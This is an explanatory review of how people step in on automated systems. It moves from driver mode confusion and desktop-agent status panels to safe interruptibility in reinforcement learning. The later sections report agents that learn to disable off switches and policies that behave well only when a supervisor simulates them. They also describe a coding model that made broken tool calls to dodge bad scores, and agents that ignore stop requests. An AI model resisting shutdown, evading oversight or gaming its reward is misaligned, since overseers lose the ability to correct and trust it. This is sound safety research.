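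Researchers could ask drivers such questions at random moments and check the answers against the car's log. But a question may prompt the driver to look at the display, which could correct a false belief before the driver answers. Eye tracking avoids this problem, though researchers must again infer the driver's belief from behaviour. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of accessibility in automated vehicles, describes work that used older drivers' gaze to infer which mode they thought the car was in.

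Plum and Shi know of no standard measure of mode awareness in driving, and recommend combining several methods. Until researchers agree on a standard measure, rates from different studies aren't comparable.

### Displays, sounds and names

Drivers don't always notice when a display shows a change of mode, even if a sound accompanies it. Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 drivers of a level 2 car on a public highway. According to Kim and colleagues, these drivers often learned of a mode change from the car's speed instead of the display. Some realised they were driving manually only when the car failed to slow down. They also missed an accidental deactivation that the car signalled with a visual cue and a sound.

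Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested an interface that indicated the automation's limits through several senses. Drivers used either this interface or a basic visual display in a simulator where the automation unexpectedly suspended itself. The multisensory interface improved mode awareness, though the effect depended on the situation.

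A purely visual indicator works least well when drivers are looking elsewhere, which is when they most need it. In *Adaptive automation*, drivers had to change a CD while the car switched its automation on and off. A bar on the dashboard showed whether the automation was on, but drivers who were looking at the CD had difficulty telling whether the car had taken control.

A system's name can also mislead. UNECE's regulation advises manufacturers not to advertise level 2 systems with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. A modest name may not be enough, though. Kim and colleagues cite interviews in which people who had used a level 2 car concluded that they weren't responsible for the driving because the car drove so well.

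### Showing what a desktop agent is doing

The user of a computer-use agent can be wrong in the same ways as a driver. The user may think the agent is working when it has stopped, or may not know which apps it is using or what will happen if they move the mouse. With OpenWork's earlier Mac agent, for example, the effect of moving the mouse depended on how the agent was controlling the app.

Developers have several ways to show what an agent is doing, and each can leave the user with a false belief:

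- A separate cursor shows where the agent is acting, provided that its window is visible. But an idle cursor could mean that the agent is planning, waiting for the user or finished. Planning takes up most of an agent's time, so the cursor is often idle even when nothing is wrong.
- A notification reports an event and then disappears. A user who dismisses a request for approval at 9:05 may still think at 9:30 that the agent is working.
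- A written record of the agent's reasoning and actions can appear in the chat or beside the cursor. Feng and colleagues warn that too little detail weakens oversight and too much overwhelms the user. The stated reasoning may also differ from what actually drives the agent.
- A floating panel stays on top of other windows, so the user can check the agent's state at any time. This is especially useful when the agent's own window is hidden.

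Chang and colleagues surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three people experienced with computer-use agents. Without a panel, some regularly switched windows to check on a task. Others waited for a notification, but after a long wait they often had to scroll through logs to work out what had happened.

### The Sidekick study

Chang and colleagues built Sidekick to reduce this effort. Its floating panel shows a one-sentence summary, a small screenshot and a colour that changes from green through yellow and orange to red as consecutive errors accumulate. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick pauses it and replays its recent actions with a spoken commentary.

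Thirty people with an average age of 22.6 did arithmetic while an agent copied exam scores into a spreadsheet in a window behind their task. The researchers had the agent enter two wrong scores in every column of 16. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so correcting a mistake was worth 15 points. Each participant did two eight-minute sessions in each of four conditions: no agent, a normal chat window, a chat window plus a text panel whose colour never changed, and Sidekick.

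| | No agent | Chat | Text panel | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | not compared | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | not compared | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Switches between tasks | not compared | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Workload (0–100) | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

With Sidekick, people left about half as many errors in the spreadsheet, without switching tasks more often or doing worse at arithmetic. They left 1.2 fewer errors than with chat. At 15 points per error, this difference accounts for 18 of the 19.5 points they gained on the spreadsheet. Sidekick's lead over chat in total score wasn't quite statistically significant.

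The text panel did no better than chat alone. One participant said its constant colour "made it seem everything was fine". A panel that looks the same whether or not the agent is in trouble may be worse than no panel, because the user stops checking.

Sidekick's green panel can also mislead. It turned yellow only after more than three errors in a row, so it could stay green after an isolated wrong score. Twenty-one participants said the colours helped them, but the replay may have done more to expose the planted mistakes. The study tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it can't separate their effects.

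The study also didn't measure mode confusion. The researchers counted errors and asked for ratings after each session, but didn't ask people during the task whether they thought the agent was working, paused or stuck. No published study appears to have directly measured mode confusion with computer-use agents.

### Design rules

The evidence supports six rules, though most of it comes from cars and aircraft:

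- Show who controls each function, for example "speed: you, steering: car". People in the survey disagreed most about functions that the driver hadn't touched, and a single "on" light says nothing about those. The display still has to be simple. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* reports that one team separated its cruise control's modes to prevent confusion and ended up with a complicated interface.
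- Make the same action have the same effect every time. The Bangalore pilot's selection had an extra effect inside a 200-foot band, and a driver who changes car brands may find that the brake pedal no longer ends steering control.
- Signal a loss of control by adding something to the display, not by removing something. When Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of a landing signal, the related indicators vanished from the screen. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.
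- Offer as few modes as possible. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between levels 2 and 3 than when it offered only level 2.
- Explain why a mode has ended. In the Gothenburg study, three drivers accounted for all six accidental deactivations. The display showed them that level 2 was off, but not that their own foot had switched it off, so they did it again.
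- Give a desktop agent a status panel that changes visibly when the agent gets stuck, and reserve green for work that the software has checked. If it has checked only that the agent is still making progress, a neutral label such as "working" is safer.

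## Resuming after a person has stepped in

A status panel that turns red can bring a user back in time to fix a mistake, but the agent then has to continue from a desktop the user has changed. Suppose an agent is booking a Friday train to Leeds and is about to pick the 9:00 when the user takes over, changes the date to Saturday, types the passenger's name and closes a pop-up. The agent's plan is still to pick the 9:00, type the name and pay. If it follows that plan, it may enter the name twice and buy a seat on a train the user never looked at.

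Resuming is harder than yielding because the agent has to work out what the user did and whether the goal is still the same, rather than only stop safely and hand over control.

### The steps of resuming

In the train example, a safe resumption would go like this:

1. Confirm that the user has finished.
2. Observe afresh, by discarding any queued clicks and taking a new screenshot.
3. Compare the page with its state before the takeover. The date and the name field are different.
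4. Revise the plan. The agent no longer needs to type the name, but it has to search again because its list of trains was for Friday.
5. Restart from the first step that still needs doing.

The comparison matters because a new screenshot doesn't show who changed what. An agent that was told to book for Friday and finds Saturday in the date field may treat it as a mistake and change it. If the agent also has the earlier screenshot, it can work out that the user probably changed the date on purpose.

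In the September 2026 version of OpenWork's Mac agent, the software enforced the second step by requiring the agent to look again before acting if the window had changed. A rule like this works even if the model doesn't recognize that something may have changed. But it covered only the window the user had selected, so it wouldn't have detected a correction to a spreadsheet the agent had read earlier in another window.

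A user can also change the goal without touching the page. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 165 web tasks by interrupting each agent 60% of the way through with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the worst completed under a quarter. Some of these tasks were probably too hard for the models even without the interruption, and newer models may well do better. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that is still struggling after that should probably ask for help.

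Starting again is the simplest way to revise a plan, but it can repeat work, such as submitting a form twice. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent of the same name that shows the user its plan and revises only the steps it hasn't done yet. The agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When the researchers repeated those 26 with a person's help, it fully completed 17 and partly completed six, with about two interventions per task. Some might have gone better on a second attempt even without help.

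When an agent resumes, it should rely on a finished step only if the result still holds. In the train example, the search is finished but its results are out of date, so the agent needs to search again.

### Who decides when to resume

With explicit resumption, the machine waits until the person tells it to continue. In OpenWork's September design, only the user could resume a paused session, from a floating panel. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*, a guide to another desktop agent, tells users to click a button to release control. If they leave the task page without doing so, the task stays in takeover mode. A user who fixes a problem at 5 p.m. and closes the page may find the agent still waiting the next morning. The agent can't safely assume that the user forgot, because some people prefer to finish the task themselves, like the takeover users that Huq and colleagues described.

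Permissions and sessions can also expire during a long wait. OpenWork's approvals lasted at most 15 minutes, so a user who spent 20 minutes on a correction had to approve the app again. Microsoft's cloud PCs reset after 30 minutes without a request from the agent, so Microsoft advises developers to save progress elsewhere so that the agent can resume on a fresh machine. The developer also has to save what the person did during the takeover, or the agent will resume from a point before the correction.

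Having to switch a system back on may also discourage people from stepping in. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 car owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The Ford and Nissan systems in the survey kept helping when the driver adjusted the car's position in its lane, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped steering. Owners watched a video of a car about to overtake a pickup that was weaving in and out of its lane, and were asked what they would do. Ford and Nissan owners were 48% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would stay hands-free.

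The survey's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, suggests that drivers get tired of reactivating the system. But Tesla's system needed the driver to reactivate it, while General Motors' could resume by itself once the driver had centred the car and stopped steering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring drivers to reactivate the system. Owners also tended to believe that their system stayed on even when it didn't, and they were describing what they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road.

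The simplest way to resume automatically is to use a timer that restarts the machine once the person has been inactive for a set time. But people also pause while they work. Suppose a user pauses 40 times during a takeover, and the pause lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 3 seconds. On average, $40e^{-\tau/3}$ of those pauses will be longer than a timer of $\tau$ seconds.

| Timer | Pauses long enough to restart the agent |
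|---|---|
| 5 s | 7.6 |
| 10 s | 1.4 |
| 20 s | 0.05 |

A five-second timer would keep restarting the agent while the user was still working. A 20-second timer would rarely do so, but it would add 20 seconds of waiting to every takeover. Real users also stop to read a document or answer the phone, so false restarts would be more common than in the table.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested a different automatic rule on a two-armed robot. While a person controls the arms, the robot's policy, the model that chooses its movements, keeps proposing movements. Software compares the camera images and the proposed movements with recordings of successful runs, and returns control to the robot when both match well enough on two checks in a row. The software searches recordings of the whole task because the person may have completed part of the task.

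The researchers moved a box out of place in ten tests, and the software returned control at the right point every time. When it compared only the camera images, 56% of its returns were valid. The scene could look right again before the robot was ready to take the correct action.

Across seven tasks, robots retrained on the corrections succeeded 80.0% of the time with automatic switching and 68.6% with manual switching. Automatic switching also took less of the operator's time, an average of 123 seconds per task instead of 180. It decided both when the person should take over and when they should stop, so the gain may not come from the rule for returning control to the robot.

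The rule also tests whether the robot can continue, not whether the person has finished. The software checks 30 times a second, so two checks in a row take less than a tenth of a second, and an operator who wants to do one more thing may already have lost control.

Whether a machine resumes automatically or waits for explicit permission should depend on how much harm a wrong restart could do. A car can resume automatically after the driver makes a small steering correction within a lane, because the driver can easily correct it again. A computer-use agent that is about to pay for something should wait for the user's permission. In case the user forgets to hand control back, the agent could ask "Continue from here?" after 20 seconds of inactivity and stay paused until the user answers.

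### Two studies of a shared canvas

A person may edit one part of a shared document while an agent works on another, so the agent has to keep checking for changes. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers in Figma, a design program in which several people can edit the same canvas.

In the first study, ten designers made web pages with an agent that worked in visible steps. Watching it gave them ideas for how to step in, such as fixing an element by hand to show what they meant. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without distinguishing the designers' edits from its own, and it sometimes misread or reverted the designers' edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working. Six of the ten also said other agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt.

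The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which keeps track of who changed what. If the designer edits the canvas while CLEO is idle, CLEO can attribute every change to the designer. While CLEO is working, it compares the results of its own actions with the canvas. For example, if it placed a button 100 pixels from the left edge and the button is now at 140, it infers that the designer moved it. This comparison is less reliable for elements nested inside other elements, because CLEO gets detailed data only for the outer layer and relies on images for the rest.

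CLEO also has to decide whether an edit is an instruction or the designer's own work. Its prompts contain these rules:

| What the designer does | What CLEO should do |
|---|---|
| Moves or restyles an element | Preserve the change and keep the plan |
| Copies part of CLEO's work | Leave the copy alone and continue with the original |
| Completes part of the plan | Do only what remains |
| Makes an edit that contradicts the plan's overall direction | Change the plan |
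| Gives a spoken instruction | Give it priority when deciding whether to change the plan |

By default, CLEO treats an edit as work to preserve and changes its plan only if there is a clear conflict. This is sensible because reverting an edit destroys the designer's work, while missing a hint only means the designer has to make another request. But it works poorly when the edit is meant as a demonstration. A designer who rounds the corners of one button may want CLEO to round the others too, but CLEO is instructed not to change its plan for styling edits. The model that chooses CLEO's next actions might still copy the style, since it receives a summary of the edit.

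Twelve designers used CLEO in the second study, making 255 requests. The researchers define a turn as one request and the work CLEO did in response. In 86 turns (33.73%), the designer worked at the same time as CLEO, in ways such as editing the same element, doing a subtask CLEO hadn't reached, or copying unfinished work to develop separately. Designers stopped CLEO early in only 7% of turns.

The studies can't establish that CLEO's tracking caused the designers' greater willingness to step in. The second study had different participants and longer tasks, and CLEO also had a new stop button and accepted spoken instructions while it worked. No group in the second study used an agent without tracking. The published counts cover what the designers did, but not how often CLEO interpreted their edits correctly.

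The figure of 33.73% is imprecise, partly because the 255 turns came from only 12 designers, each with their own habits. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way if the turns were independent, but about 13 points if differences between designers accounted for a fifth of the variation. All the designers were experienced with AI tools, and they worked with CLEO for a single day before returning for interviews. Son and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

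### Turning corrections into training data

When a person corrects a robot, the correction can also teach it to avoid the same mistake. In a human-gated correction loop, the person decides when to intervene:

1. The robot runs its current policy while a person watches.
2. When the robot starts to go wrong, the person takes over and does the movement properly.
3. Software records what the robot's sensors detected and what the person did.
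4. The person returns control, and the robot carries on.
5. The software adds the recordings to the training data and updates the policy.
6. The robot runs the new policy, and the person corrects the mistakes that remain.

The loop is efficient because the corrections come from situations the robot gets into. An expert demonstrating how to pack a toolbox rarely drops a tool halfway, so ordinary demonstrations don't teach a robot how to recover.

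*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a loop to robot models that turn random noise into movements. The software works out which noise would have produced the person's correction, then trains a small network to supply similar noise in similar situations, leaving the large model unchanged. After ten episodes with corrections, a robot's success at packing a toolbox rose from 13% to 80% (from 4 to 24 out of 30 attempts). Retraining the large model on full demonstrations reached 63%. The gains on other tasks were smaller, and the method can't teach movements that the large model can't produce.

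People's corrections aren't always good examples for a robot to copy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. The researchers therefore used the corrections as suggestions of movements to try, and let the robot choose a better movement if it found one.

Desktop agents can collect similar data. Bytebot records everything the user does during a takeover in the same format as the agent's own actions, with a screenshot of each action. It warns users not to enter anything they don't want it to capture, but entering a password is a common reason to take over.

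A desktop user's edits are also harder to learn from, because many don't correct anything. In 14.5% of turns in the CLEO study, designers stepped in partly because they wanted to see or use a result sooner. Software that treated those edits as corrections would train the agent to avoid good work.

### What it means when nobody intervenes

A robot usually works for much longer without an intervention than with one, so it would be useful to learn from those periods too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that if a person chose not to intervene, the robot's actions were good enough. In simplified form, their model of the person is

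$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{robot}} - c).$$

Here $Q_{\text{person}}$ is the value of what the person would do, $Q_{\text{robot}}$ is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the result into the probability that the person steps in. If the person's action is better by 1 unit and stepping in takes no effort, they intervene 84% of the time. If stepping in takes 2 units of effort instead, they intervene 16% of the time. The software can therefore conclude less from a person not intervening when it is harder to take over.

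The person may also not be watching. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that learning from interventions requires someone who watches constantly and reacts quickly. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 20% of its steps, and a person who is watching corrects 90% of the mistakes and never intervenes otherwise. Mistakes then make up 2.4% of the steps without an intervention if the person always watches, and 12% if they watch half the time. Software that treated every step without an intervention as approved would, in the second case, train the robot on data with about five times the rate of mistakes.

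Even attentive people intervene late. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, so the mistake behind the problem may have come several steps earlier, when nobody objected. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy called TORL-VLA, which doesn't credit the robot's earlier actions for a success that comes after a person has taken over.

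The same ambiguity affects the intervention rate, which researchers often use to measure progress. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a paper on a clothes-folding robot, treats the rate as a sign of whether the robot needs more teaching. In *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. The robot had clearly improved, since its policy completed six of the seven fourth-round episodes. Without the completion count, the drop in interventions could just as well have meant that the operators had stopped paying attention.

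On a desktop, inattention is normal because users delegate work to do something else. Designers turned to other work at some point in 69% of turns with CLEO. Son and colleagues warn that this shift in attention may reflect competing priorities rather than approval of the agent's actions.

Checking the result is safer. Murray and colleagues' software learns from a robot's unassisted runs only if they succeeded. A desktop agent's software could also record whether the agent's window was visible, and ignore the absence of corrections while the window was hidden.

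A stop without a correction gives the machine even less to learn from, since it rules out one action without showing a better one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander with an emergency stop that triggered if it descended too fast near the ground. When they trained the lander only to avoid being stopped, it learned to stay in the air. Their method also kept it close to its earlier behaviour, which included some knowledge of how to land, and the lander landed successfully.

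## How interruptions change what an agent learns

Pronovost and colleagues trained their simulated lander to avoid stops, but a machine can also learn this by accident if stops reduce the reward it gets for its ordinary task.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its state, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to increase its expected total reward. Many algorithms do this by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and mostly choosing the action with the highest estimate.

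*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes and the shutdowns were not part of the task. An agent that can reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

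### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- $I(h)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the history $h$ calls for a stop. It might be 1 when somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
- $\theta_t$ is the probability that such a call takes effect at step $t$.
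- $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still.

If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, it actually chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The agent is safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, it learns to do as well as possible in a world without them. Let $h_t$ be the interrupted history up to step $t$. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the reward that the best policy would earn from then on if nobody interrupted again, and $V^\pi(h_t)$ what the agent's own policy would earn. For any $I$ and any $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there must be a sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 and for which, with probability 1,

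$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr] = 0.$$

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) say in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor or by a detour. Reaching it through the corridor is worth 10, and reaching it by the detour is worth 7. Half the time, somebody in the corridor makes the robot turn back, and the attempt is worth 0. Without interruptions, the corridor is the better route.

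Two standard algorithms draw opposite conclusions from this experience. Q-learning updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr],$$

and Sarsa by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The discount $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but is 1 in this example. The rules differ only in which next action, $a'$, they use. Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes in $s'$, even if a person imposed it. Q-learning uses the best action in $s'$, whether or not the robot takes it.

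The table shows the value of the term in square brackets when the robot has just entered the corridor and has already learned that going on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| The robot goes on | 10 | 10 |
| A person turns it back | 10 | 0 |
| Long-run estimate for the corridor | 10 | 5 |
| Estimate for the detour | 7 | 7 |
| Route the robot learns | Corridor | Detour |

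Sarsa's estimate is the accurate one as long as people keep interrupting. The Sarsa robot switches to the detour once people interrupt more than 30% of its trips. The Q-learning robot keeps entering the corridor and earns 5 per trip on average, when the detour would have earned it 7. Safe interruptibility therefore lowers what the robot earns, but the loss is worth accepting if the designers want the robot to use the corridor whenever it can.

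Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, then modified Sarsa to make it safely interruptible. Their variant draws the next action $a'$ from the robot's own policy, even when a person has imposed a different action. In the corridor, the robot would continue under its own policy, so the estimate rises to 10.

Whether interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on which next action its update uses. Researchers first thought that Q-learning and Sarsa differed because Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't the reason, because the repaired Sarsa ignores interruptions while still learning about its own current policy.

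### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning applies only to an agent that has a finite number of states and can get from any state to any other. This excludes a robot that can fall down the stairs and break. The agent must also keep a separate estimate for every action in every state, and try every action in every state infinitely often.

Interruptions can prevent that exploration. If people always turned the robot back, it would never learn what is at the end of the corridor. Orseau and Armstrong therefore use $\theta_t$ to let the stop fail occasionally. One of their schedules is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, the chance that the robot ignores the button on any one step is about 7% after a million steps and still nearly 5% after a billion.

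A safety engineer would not accept this in a protective stop. But El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that such slow schedules are for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. In the example, people turn the robot back only half the time, so it completes enough trips to learn from even if the button works every time.

The result also holds only in the limit. It doesn't specify how many steps the robot needs to stop avoiding the corridor, and ordinary software may not meet its conditions. Langlois and Everitt trained the repaired Sarsa 15 times in a small simulated world with an off switch, for up to 100 million steps. It mostly left the switch alone, as the theory predicts, but some runs fluctuated between leaving it and disabling it, and the average chance of disabling it rose near the end. They attribute this to using a fixed learning rate, when the proof requires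 one that shrinks.

### The off-switch gridworld

That simulated world comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues. An agent on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at 100 steps. It can also detour to a button that disables the interruption.

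Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. Going straight earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29. Pressing the button first earns 38 every time. An agent that maximises its actual reward will press the button, whereas a safely interruptible agent will go straight, because the 42 it would earn without an interruption is more than 38.

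Leike and colleagues trained two agents. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, ignored the button, but only after the researchers changed its software to record the action carried out instead of the one the agent chose. For example, when the agent chose "left" but the interruption changed this to "up", into a wall, the software had to record "up".

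In the corridor example, suppose the robot's log records "go on" even when a person has turned the robot back. Half of the recorded attempts to go on then earn no reward, so Q-learning estimates the value of going on at 5 and the robot takes the detour. The update rule can't distinguish the interruptions from a feature of the environment, such as a door that is locked half the time.

Sometimes an agent should learn from a change to its actions. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, after which it moves mostly at random. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms on versions of both problems. One, evolution strategies, tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most reward.

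| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms handled both a person's stop and a worn motor correctly, because each either accounts for changed actions in both cases or ignores them in both. A designer can get both right with Q-learning by choosing which action to log. When a person stops the robot, the log should contain the action the robot carried out. When a worn motor sometimes fails to respond, it should contain the action the robot intended, so that the robot learns to take an easier route.

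An agent that does account for interruptions may learn to hide what triggers them. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, agents could do a task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. A supervisor aborted the real task if the agent's policy exploited the flaw in a simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Agents trained with Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning result arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

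Ordinary training also proved insufficient in more recent gridworld experiments. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) added a second interruption cell whose stops came from an unauthorised source, and wanted agents to disable only that one. Standard actor-critic training, which includes A2C, almost never produced this behaviour, even when agents received a bonus for accepting authorised stops or were forced by software to accept them. A redesigned reward usually did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues rewarded agents for showing no preference between short and long episodes. The agents became almost perfectly neutral and remained useful, though again only in gridworlds.

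### A robot stopped by bystanders

Suppose a hospital delivery robot learns its routes on the job, and staff outside the canteen press its stop button on half of its lunchtime trips. The robot may learn to avoid the canteen if it uses Sarsa, but it will keep coming back if it uses Q-learning.

Whether the robot should learn from being stopped depends on why people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so a stop adds no information about what people want. That assumption is reasonable if visitors press the button out of curiosity, and learning to take a detour then only delays deliveries. But if people stop the robot because it is blocking the queue, staff would like it to stay away. A stop alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a designer could have the robot ignore stops when it learns routes and give staff a separate way to close the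 corridor at lunchtime.

An agent should also plan for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, for instance by not starting a delivery at 1:59. They suggest that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

An agent can also learn to discourage people from intervening, which is more harmful than learning to avoid a corridor. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road that learn to arrive quickly without getting too close to each other. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake but no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the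 road.

Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this, because each car also learns from how the other behaves when interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the cars can avoid the problem if their software detects interruptions and removes the affected observations before learning.

Some training methods deliberately penalize a robot when a person intervenes. *UniIntervene* (2026), a method for teaching real robots to handle objects, trains them to earn as much task reward as possible with as few human interventions as possible. This makes sense if people step in only when the robot is stuck. If they also step in for their own safety, the same objective could reward a robot for making itself hard to stop.

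### A desktop agent whose interrupted runs count as failures

Developers often train computer-use agents and similar systems on whole runs. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training software scores each result and makes the actions in the better runs more likely.

Suppose an agent can fill in an expense form in a visible window or with a background script. In the window, it always succeeds unless the user interrupts, which happens half the time. The user doesn't see the script and so never interrupts it, but it succeeds only 70% of the time. If successful runs score 1 and failed or interrupted runs score 0, the window averages 0.5 and the script averages 0.7. Training then favours the script, even though it makes more mistakes and is harder to supervise.

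The shift happens because users interrupt one method more than the other. If they stopped every run, all the runs in a group would score zero, which gives this kind of training no signal, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Maco-RL*.

Developers can handle interrupted runs in several ways:

| Treatment | Average score for the visible window | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0.5 | The agent learns to avoid interruptions |
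| Leave them out | 1.0 | The agent learns to provoke interruptions when it is failing |
| Score the work as it stands | Depends on how much was done | The user's own work may count as the agent's |
| Finish them in a copy of the desktop | 1.0 | The copy may behave differently from the real desktop |

Developers commonly leave runs with technical faults out of training. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), for example, describes filtering out runs with timeouts and server errors. This is reasonable when the fault is unrelated to the agent's actions, but users tend to interrupt runs that are going badly.

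*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of the problem. If we ignore discounting, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. The second action sometimes leads to a state where a person always interrupts. Deleting the interrupted episodes leaves only the second action's better outcomes, so its estimated value rises to 2/3. The agent then prefers the worse action, so it is interrupted more often.

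Something similar happened with Composer, a model that Cursor trains for its code editor using real users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this spared it a bad score. Counting the broken calls as failures fixed the problem. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company changed the reward to stop this. An agent trained without its interrupted runs could learn to get itself stopped in the same way.

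Discarding runs can also leave too little to learn from. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a system that ignored every run reaching a length limit. Many good runs were long, so this removed most of the data and training stalled. The remedy was to raise the limit so the runs could finish.

If training scores the work as it stands, an interruption doesn't by itself count for or against the agent. In *QwenGyre* (2026), a training system for long tasks, an evaluator scores the files left by the whole run, so an interrupted sub-agent doesn't determine the reward. On a shared desktop, the software would also have to separate the agent's work from whatever the user did after taking over.

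Finishing an interrupted run in a copy of the environment comes closest to the idea behind safe interruptibility, because the agent gets the score it would have earned without the stop. Leike and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. For an expense form, the software could restore a snapshot from just before the user stepped in and let the agent finish there. This fails if the user stopped the agent because of a mistake that the scorer would miss. If the agent was entering a private expense that the scorer would accept, it would still be rewarded for the entry the user tried to prevent.

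### What remains conjecture for language models

The theorem doesn't cover language-model training, which mostly adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues say that the basic version, policy gradient, is not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Langlois and Everitt proved that a policy that maximises its actual reward takes interruptions into account, so it is plausible that language models would learn to avoid stops that lower their scores.

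That is still a conjecture. Training may end long before a model reaches such a policy, and the tasks may never include a user who interrupts. Training data also contains many accounts of machines that resist being switched off, so a model could resist a stop even if no stop had ever reduced its reward. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that current agents failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of stop requests, depending on the set of tasks, but such tests can't show whether training on interrupted runs caused the failures.

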